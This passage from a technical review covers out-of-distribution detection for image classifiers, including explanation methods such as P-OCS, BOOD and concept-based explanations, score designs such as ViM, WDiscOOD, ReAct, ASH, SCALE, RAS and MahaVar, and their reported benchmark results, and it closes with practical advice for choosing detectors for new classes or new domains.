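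To explain a flag, Stoica and colleagues show the nearest training images from the predicted class and from other classes. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it labelled as a 3. The closest 3s looked unlike the 8, and the input's features were closer to those of a 2. None of the retrieved digits matched the input, which suggests a new class. In another case, the network labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the nearest images from other classes were 5s that resembled it, so a person could recognise the input as a familiar digit with an unusual appearance.

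### Moving only the leftover features

P-OCS moves a feature vector at random, but only in directions where familiar features vary little. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute the principal components of familiar features and keep the leading ones fixed. If the columns of $U_\perp$ are the remaining components, one step changes the centred vector $z_0 = z-\mu$ to $z_1$, where

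$$z_1 - z_0 = U_\perp (A-I)\,U_\perp^\top z_0$$

The random matrix $A$ mixes and rescales the remaining components. A longer movement means a less familiar input.

In the formula, the movement depends only on the part of the input outside the leading components. If $A$ multiplied that part by a constant, P-OCS would rank inputs exactly as the reconstruction error of ordinary PCA does. In the small classifier, with the first two features as the leading components, $(4,0,1)$ moves but $(1,0,0)$ doesn't. So P-OCS can detect that an input is unusual outside the leading components, but not that a familiar feature has become weak within them.

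On a dataset of skin images, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% after one step and no gain from further steps. They don't say what the unfamiliar images were, so it's hard to judge how demanding the test was. Without any movement, they report an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR@95 of 42.04%, which can't both be right. If 42% of unfamiliar images score as more familiar than the least familiar 5% of familiar ones, at least 2.1% of pairs are in the wrong order, so AUROC can't exceed 97.9%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the random movement helps.

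The choice of layer made a large difference. The best layer tested before the final pooling step, which averages each feature over the image, reached 87.5%. On ImageNet, P-OCS beat versions of MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance that cap large activations. Comparing P-OCS with the plain reconstruction error would be more informative, since both use the same part of the features.

### Crossing a boundary and drawing the result

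*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) moves an input's features and turns the moved features into pictures. It uses these pictures as artificial outliers for training a detector, not as explanations, but they also show the effect of a feature change.

They first train an encoder to match each image's features to CLIP's representation of its class name. They then move the features of familiar images in small steps that increase the classification loss:

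$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big)$$

BOOD estimates a feature's distance to the boundary by counting the steps needed to change the predicted class. It selects the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, moves them across the boundary and then adds two more steps. Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text by gradually removing noise, then generates images using the moved features in place of the class name.

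Pushing the features across the boundary was essential. On CIFAR-100, a detector trained on pictures made from boundary features that had not been moved had an AUROC of only 7.8%, probably because those pictures still showed familiar classes. Moving randomly chosen features across the boundary gave 89.8%, and moving those closest to it gave 97.4%. Moving features too far past the boundary also made the detector worse, because the pictures gradually turned into another known class.

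DreamOOD, an earlier method that also generates outliers with a diffusion model, uses improbable features instead of boundary features. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 40.3% of unfamiliar images, while BOOD accepted 10.7%. This suggests that features just past a class boundary can make useful training outliers. But BOOD's advantage was much smaller on 100 ImageNet classes (35.4%, compared with 38.8% for DreamOOD).

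BOOD's steps cross the boundary between two known classes, which is not the same as the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the small classifier, they would move $(4,0,0)$ through $(2,2,0)$ towards $(0,4,0)$, the mean of class 2. They would not produce $(4,0,1)$, because the loss has no gradient along the third feature. The pictures can therefore show what lies between classes but miss inputs that are unusual only in features the classifier does not use.

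### Explaining a verdict with concepts

A change in "fur" may be easier to understand than a change in feature 317. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) represents each concept as a direction in the features of a convolutional layer. An image's concept score measures how strongly its features point along that direction. A small network $g$ approximates the original features from the concept scores alone, and the detector runs on the approximated features $\hat z$.

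If the concepts capture what the detector uses, it should perform equally well on the rebuilt features. Detection completeness measures this:

$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \text{AUROC}(\hat z) - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}(z) - 0.5}$$

If a detector's AUROC is 90% on the original features and 86% on the rebuilt ones, completeness is 0.9. Concept separability instead asks whether accepted and flagged inputs have different concept scores:

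$$J_{\text{sep}} = \operatorname{tr}\big(S_{\text{within}}^{-1}S_{\text{between}}\big)$$

Here $S_{\text{between}}$ measures the gap between the two groups' average scores, and $S_{\text{within}}$ the spread inside each group. The formula resembles the Fisher ratio, but it groups inputs by the detector's verdict rather than by class.

Choi and colleagues learn the concepts and $g$ together. Training rewards correct classification from the rebuilt features, high separability, and concepts that are distinct from one another and apply to coherent image regions. It penalises differences between the original and rebuilt features, and between the detector's scores on the two. Training also requires auxiliary outliers, for which they used everyday photographs.

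They tested five detectors, including MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, on a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal. Concepts learned for the classifier alone preserved nearly all of its accuracy, but their detection completeness was only 0.67 to 0.77 when the unfamiliar data were photographs of places. The full method raised this to between 0.94 and 0.97. The classifier's concepts weren't enough even for energy, which uses only the logits, because features rebuilt from those concepts can give the right label without giving the right energy.

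In one example, the energy detector judged images that the network had labelled as collies. Choi and colleagues interpreted the most important concepts as "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector treated one photograph from the places dataset as in-distribution because it contained dog fur, and its fur score was as high as an ordinary collie's. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted this kind of error.

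The detector also flagged an image of a horse that the network had mistaken for a collie, although horses were among the training classes. Its concept scores differed from those of typical collies, and the image was also unusual for a horse. Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied images of horses to the training data, such as horses with black and white hair.

### Testing the explanations

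A concept can predict a verdict without causing it. Suppose the small classifier's familiar inputs lie at $(4,0,0)$, its unfamiliar inputs lie at $(1,0,1)$, and the detector uses energy. A concept based only on the third feature separates the groups perfectly. The first feature is always 4 when the third is 0, and 1 when the third is 1, so $g$ can rebuild the whole vector and detection completeness is 1. Yet setting the third feature of $(1,0,1)$ to zero leaves the energy score at 1.31, while raising the first feature to 4 increases it to 4.02.

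Choi and colleagues rank concepts by their Shapley value, which is the average gain in completeness from adding a concept to subsets of the other concepts. But if a second concept measures the first feature, either one alone gives full completeness, so both get the same Shapley value even though only one affects the detector's verdict. Changing one concept at a time and recomputing the detector's score would show which one does.

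Moving the features directly shows what the detector responds to, but the changed features may not correspond to any image. In the earlier example of an encoder with one weight feeding both the first and third features, the third is always half the first, so no input can lose one and keep the other. Changing the pixels instead guarantees that an input with the new features exists, but the search may find changes that people can't interpret.

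A diffusion model always produces a picture, even from features that no real image has. Researchers can check the picture by passing it back through the encoder and comparing its features with the intended ones. Even a match wouldn't show that everything visible in the picture matters to the detector. Liang and colleagues gave an X-ray almost the same features as a photograph, so many different pictures can often fit the same features, and the diffusion model may add a background or style from its own training data.

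Using real training images as explanations avoids invented content, but the nearest one may differ from the input in many ways. It can show a person which images the network represents similarly without showing which difference led to the flag. Stoica and colleagues show only selected examples of their explanations, and Choi and colleagues did not test theirs with users. In a useful experiment, people would predict whether the detector flags new images, with and without the explanations.

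## How should a detector combine these signals?

In the small classifier, only the third feature shows that the input at $(4,0,1)$ is out-of-distribution, and only the weak class feature shows that the input at $(1,0,0)$ is. A detector needs both signals to flag both inputs. Some detectors compute a separate quantity for each signal and add them, while others alter the features before the head turns them into logits.

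### An extra logit for the leftover features

*ViM*, by Wang and colleagues, adds one artificial class to the classifier for unfamiliar inputs. It subtracts the origin $o$ defined earlier from each training feature and keeps the $D$ principal directions in which the resulting vectors extend furthest. The residual $z_\perp$ is the part of $z-o$ outside the subspace these directions span.

The length of the residual can't serve as a logit directly, because it would have no effect if it were tiny compared with the real logits. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply it by a constant, chosen so that the new logit and the highest real logit have the same average on training images:

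$$f_0 = \alpha\lVert z_\perp\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average of } \max_c f_c}{\text{average of } \lVert z_\perp\rVert}$$

Finally, they apply softmax to all $C+1$ logits and use the probability of the artificial class to measure unfamiliarity:

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{f_0}}{e^{f_0} + \sum_c e^{f_c}}$$

The logarithm of the odds $p_0/(1-p_0)$ is $f_0 - S_{\text{energy}}$. Ranking inputs by $p_0$ is therefore the same as ranking them by

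$$S_{\text{ViM}} = S_{\text{energy}} - \alpha\lVert z_\perp\rVert$$

with the order reversed so that higher scores are more familiar.

Suppose the small classifier has 100 ignored features instead of one, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its two class features each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the class features form the principal subspace, the residual of a familiar input has a length of about 1. The average maximum logit is 4, so $\alpha$ is also about 4.

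| Input | $S_{\text{energy}}$ | Residual length | $S_{\text{ViM}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical image of class 1 | 4.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Class feature falls from 4 to 1 | 1.31 | 1.00 | −2.69 |
| One ignored feature shifts by 1 | 4.02 | 1.41 | −1.64 |

A threshold of about −0.9 accepts 95% of familiar inputs and flags both unusual ones. Energy alone would miss the shifted feature, and the residual alone would miss the weak one. ViM would do worse with a single ignored feature, because $\alpha$ matches the averages of two quantities but not how much they vary. The average residual would be only 0.08, so $\alpha$ would be about 50, and ordinary variation in that feature would swamp the energy.

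Wang and colleagues tested ViM in 2022 with ImageNet as the familiar data. On BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9% over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, 84.1% for the residual alone and 78.5% for energy. One of the four, ImageNet-O, consists of images selected because they fool detectors, and MSP reached only 57.1% on it. Without that dataset, ViM's lead over the next best method shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.9. On a vision transformer, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance were nearly equal, at 96.2% and 96.0%.

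ViM gained less over other methods where the residual was small. On BiT, textures had the largest residuals (8.16 on average), and ViM had the best result there, at 98.9%. iNaturalist had the smallest residuals (4.65), and two other detectors beat ViM's 89.3%. Changing $D$ over a wide range made little difference. Rescaling $\alpha$ could help on one dataset, but the original value worked best overall.

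Newer detectors have outperformed ViM. In *MahaVar*'s ImageNet comparison, ViM averaged 85.9% over three networks, well above energy (73.6%) but below Mahalanobis++ (87.8%). With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, ViM scored slightly below energy (79.2% against 80.3%). This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that hybrids don't consistently perform best.

### Two distances without the head

*WDiscOOD*, by Chen and colleagues, combines similar information but doesn't use the head. It first whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction. It then puts the directions with the highest Fisher ratios into a discriminative subspace and the remaining directions into a residual subspace. If $a_c$ is the distance to the mean of class $c$ in the first subspace and $r$ is the distance to the overall mean in the second, the score is

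$$S_{\text{WD}} = -\min_c a_c - \alpha r$$

This is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. If the discriminative subspace contains all the differences between class means, every class has the same mean in the residual subspace, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$d^2(z,\mu_c) = a_c^2 + r^2$$

The Mahalanobis distance therefore fixes the balance between the two parts, while WDiscOOD can adjust it. In the original small classifier, where the class features have a standard deviation of 0.5, the discriminative subspace is spanned by $(1,-1,0)$. The input at $(4,0,1)$ has $a_1 = 0$ and $r = 10$, while the input at $(1,0,0)$ has $a_1 = r = 4.2$.

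On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, WDiscOOD averaged 87.2% over six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 84.9% for ViM. On a vision transformer, all three were within 0.2 points of each other. Energy was no better than guessing on this ResNet-50 (49.8%), although it worked well on other ResNet-50 networks. Because ViM includes the energy, this network probably put ViM at a disadvantage.

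The discriminative subspace was better at detecting images from iNaturalist and two datasets of scenes, while the residual subspace was better on textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Without whitening, the combined score's AUROC on the ResNet-50 fell from 87.2% to 81.2%. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to encoders trained without a classification head, where it slightly outperformed the Mahalanobis distance.

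### Clipping, pruning and scaling features

Activation shaping changes the feature values and then computes the energy as usual. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, replace every feature above a limit $c$ with $c$ itself:

$$\bar z_j = \min(z_j, c)$$

Some detectors clip large feature values at a limit set by a high percentile of the values for familiar images. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the average feature values of familiar images in an ImageNet ResNet-50 are nearly uniform, while those of unfamiliar images vary more and have sharp peaks. Clipping removes the peaks, so it lowers the logits of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones.

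ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, does nearly the reverse. It sets most of an image's features to zero and keeps the largest. One version, ASH-P, leaves the survivors unchanged. Another, ASH-S, multiplies them by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

Here $Q$ is the sum of all the image's features and $Q_p$ is the sum of those that remain after pruning. The factor is larger for images whose activity is spread over many features. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, argue that the scaling improves detection but the pruning hurts it. Their method, SCALE, multiplies every feature by $e^r$ without pruning any.

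An example with four features shows the difference. Suppose a familiar image has the features $(5,4,3,2)$ and an unfamiliar one has $(10,2,1,1)$. If the weights for the predicted class are all 1, both logits are 14. In this example, ReAct clips each feature at 6, and the other methods compute $Q_p$ from the two largest features.

| Method | Familiar logit | Unfamiliar logit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 14 |
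| ReAct | 14 | 10 |
| ASH-P (pruning only) | 9 | 12 |
| ASH-S (pruning and scaling) | 42.6 | 38.5 |
| SCALE (scaling only) | 66.3 | 45.0 |

If one logit is far above the others, the energy nearly equals that logit. Scaling therefore raises the familiar image's energy more, while pruning alone makes the unfamiliar image look more familiar.

Xu and colleagues prove that, over some range of percentiles, familiar images get larger factors than unfamiliar ones if their features have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation and follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values replaced by zero. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE raised AUROC on near-OOD images from 75.9% to 81.4%, while ASH-S reached 79.6% and ReAct 77.4%. SCALE left classification accuracy at 76.2%, whereas ASH-S and ReAct lowered it slightly.

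In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that the assumption about the ratio held in only one of the four main OpenOOD set-ups. In their CIFAR-10 network, unfamiliar images had weaker peaks than familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on ImageNet. But SCALE beat energy in three of the four set-ups, so scaling can help even when the assumption fails.

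A more serious problem is that $r$ no longer measures how widely the activity is spread when features can be negative, as they can in many transformers and recent convolutional networks. For the features $(5,4,-4,-4)$, $Q$ is 1 and $Q_p$ is 9, so $r$ is only 0.11. The table gives average AUROCs (%) from Guglielmo and Masana, with the familiar data in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet) | ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) |
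|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.0 | 84.0 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH-S | 82.9 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 90.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 90.2 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

RAS, Guglielmo and Masana's own method, sorts the features of each familiar image by size and averages the sorted lists. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature with the largest value in this average list, the second largest with the second, and so on. Every image then has the same values, and only their arrangement differs. RAS needs no tuning, while the figures for ReAct, ASH and SCALE come from settings tuned on unfamiliar images.

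RAS also shows that shaping can improve detection without moving the average energies apart. On the ResNet-50, it reduced the gap between the average energies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs from 4.85 to 4.39, but AUROC rose because the energies within each group varied less.

### The spread of distances across classes

The usual Mahalanobis score keeps only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon, in *MahaVar*, add the variance of the squared distances to all the classes:

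$$S_{\text{MahaVar}} = -\min_c d^2(\hat z,\mu_c) + \alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\big[d^2(\hat z,\mu_c)\big], \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The means and covariance also come from features of length 1. A familiar input tends to lie close to one class mean and far from the rest. With four classes, its squared distances might be 0, 16, 16 and 16, which have a variance of 48. An unfamiliar input might have squared distances of 10, 12, 12 and 12, which have a variance of 0.75.

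Kim and Yoon connect this pattern to neural collapse. If the class means are all a distance $K$ apart and the input lies exactly on one of them, the variance of its squared Euclidean distances is

$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}$$

An input equally far from all the means has a variance of zero.

In the expansion of the Mahalanobis distance given earlier, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so it does not affect the variance. In the small classifier, the squared distances to the two means are 0 and 128 for $(4,0,0)$, and 100 and 228 for $(4,0,1)$, so the variance is the same for both inputs. Apart from the effect of scaling vectors to length 1, the new term therefore measures only class-separating directions, and the nearest distance covers the others.

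Averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers trained on ImageNet, the variance alone had an AUROC of 59.9%, but adding it to Mahalanobis++ raised AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6% and lowered the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 47.4% to 44.7%. This combination, MahaVar, had the best averages in the comparison, although SCALE was better on the ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had a higher AUROC than MahaVar (91.8% against 91.1%).

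The gain was about 1.2 points on the two networks with more features than classes, but only 0.3 on ViT-B, which has fewer features than classes and so doesn't have enough dimensions for all the class means to be equally far apart. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, but anyone can check the number of features before choosing a detector. Choosing $\alpha$ is harder, because Kim and Yoon tune it on unfamiliar images. On the ResNet-50, raising $\alpha$ from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 reduced AUROC on those images from 92.8% to 89.3%. A version that uses a ratio and has no $\alpha$ did about as well on that network.

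### When the rankings change

Changing only how a network is trained can change which detector works best. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, and no detector was best on all of them.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied more factors at once. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They used three training methods, which differed in how the network learned to express confidence or decline to answer, and repeated each with five sets of random starting weights. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near,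 middle and far groups by distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. For each condition, they listed the scores that were statistically tied with the best.

| Unfamiliar data | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | Cosine to class weights, boundary distance, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far | Cosine to class weights, boundary distance, energy weighted by nearest neighbours | Residual length, ViM, a score called pNML |

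The unfamiliar images were scenes, house numbers and textures, so even the near group doesn't test new classes from the same image collection.

The head weights also lined up more closely with the class means in VGG-13 than in the transformers. On a scale from 0 (perfect alignment) to 2 (none), the averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. The angle between a feature vector and the weights is a good measure of how well the vector fits a class when the weights and means line up, but the residual may add more information when they don't. The architectures also differed in pretraining, so this comparison can't show that alignment causes the change in rankings.

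Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measures of neural collapse to predict which detection scores would suit a new network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 results and applied it to ResNet-18 networks without using any unfamiliar images for those networks. It recommended about eight of the 22 scores. The gap between the best recommended score and the best of all 22 was smaller than the gap for the strongest single score, by 55% for near data, 75% for middle data and 80% for far data.

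This comparison favours the predictor because it assumes that the user can identify the best of eight scores. Compared with random lists of the same length, the reductions were about 36%, 36% and 65%. The predictor did no better than a random list on fine-tuned transformers or on 47 ImageNet networks. It is therefore useful for closely related convolutional networks, but not in general.

### A classifier that will meet new classes

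Suppose a classifier recognises 200 dishes from photographs and will also receive photographs of other dishes. These will have the same style as the photographs of known dishes, so the detector should use the logits and the class-separating directions. MSP is a sensible baseline, since no detector beat it by a full point on ImageNet-OOD. The other candidates should compare the input's features with those of the known classes, as Mahalanobis++, MahaVar and COSTARR do. SCALE is also worth trying if the features are never negative.

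The developers can check the signs of the features, and whether their lengths vary between classes, using only familiar photographs. If the lengths vary a lot, unit-length or radial scaling may help. The developers should also check false alarms separately for each dish, because a threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar photographs might reject half the photographs of one dish.

They can also retrain the network without 40 of the dishes and use those as unfamiliar examples. This needs no new data, but the retrained network may learn fewer features because it sees fewer dishes, so the test could underestimate how well the full network detects unfamiliar dishes.

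Measuring how many unlisted dishes the deployed detector misses requires photographs of such dishes. These photographs are also the best way to choose between MSP and the maximum logit, because new dishes could produce either shorter or longer feature vectors than listed ones. They are also the best way to set SCALE's percentile and MahaVar's $\alpha$.

### A classifier that will meet other domains

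If a classifier trained on tissue slides may receive X-rays or ordinary photographs, the most useful features are those that vary little among slides, including directions the head ignores. The Mahalanobis distance is a good first choice because it worked far better than the energy score on Yang and colleagues' colon slides. ViM is a reasonable alternative, especially on a fine-tuned transformer, and ActSub also uses the ignored directions.

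The developers can use the slides alone to check whether training has compressed the features. An effective rank close to the number of tissue types suggests that it has, and teacher-guided training may then help more than a new detector. The developers should also check that any constant added to the variances is small compared with the smallest variances. They can use slides with altered brightness, colour or focus to test whether the detector would reject usable images.

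The developers also need images from other domains, because none of these checks shows how much an X-ray's features will differ from those of a slide. Such images are easier to collect than examples of unknown tissue. The developers should use some of these datasets to choose the layer and settings and keep others for the final test, since a detector can learn to recognise the datasets used to tune it. The test should include other kinds of microscope image as well as photographs, because photographs are much easier to tell from slides.

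A system that faces both problems can run two detectors and flag an input if either one does. If each accepts 97.5% of familiar inputs, the pair accepts at least 95%. Keeping the detectors separate avoids having to choose a weight for a combined score, and the system can record which one raised the flag. However, an input that is slightly unusual in both respects may pass both detectors even if a combined score might have caught it.
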